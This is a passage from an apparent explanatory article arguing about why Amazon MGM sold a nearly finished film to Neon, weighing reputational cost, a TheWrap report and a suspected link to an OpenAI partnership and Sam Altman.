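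The decision damaged Amazon's reputation as well as losing it money. TheWrap wrote that if Amazon dropped the film because of the OpenAI deal, it was the first studio to abandon a nearly complete film for such a reason. A top manager told the site that filmmakers would "think twice" about bringing projects to Amazon MGM. A studio still trying to establish itself would probably not accept that damage over a modest box-office forecast, which is another reason to suspect a wider corporate motive.

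Selling the film was a poor way to protect Altman, if that was Amazon's aim. Neon scheduled the release for 2026, earlier than Amazon had planned, and the controversy brought the film publicity that Siegler thought could only help. The sale did keep Amazon's name off an attack on its new partner, which may have been all Amazon wanted.
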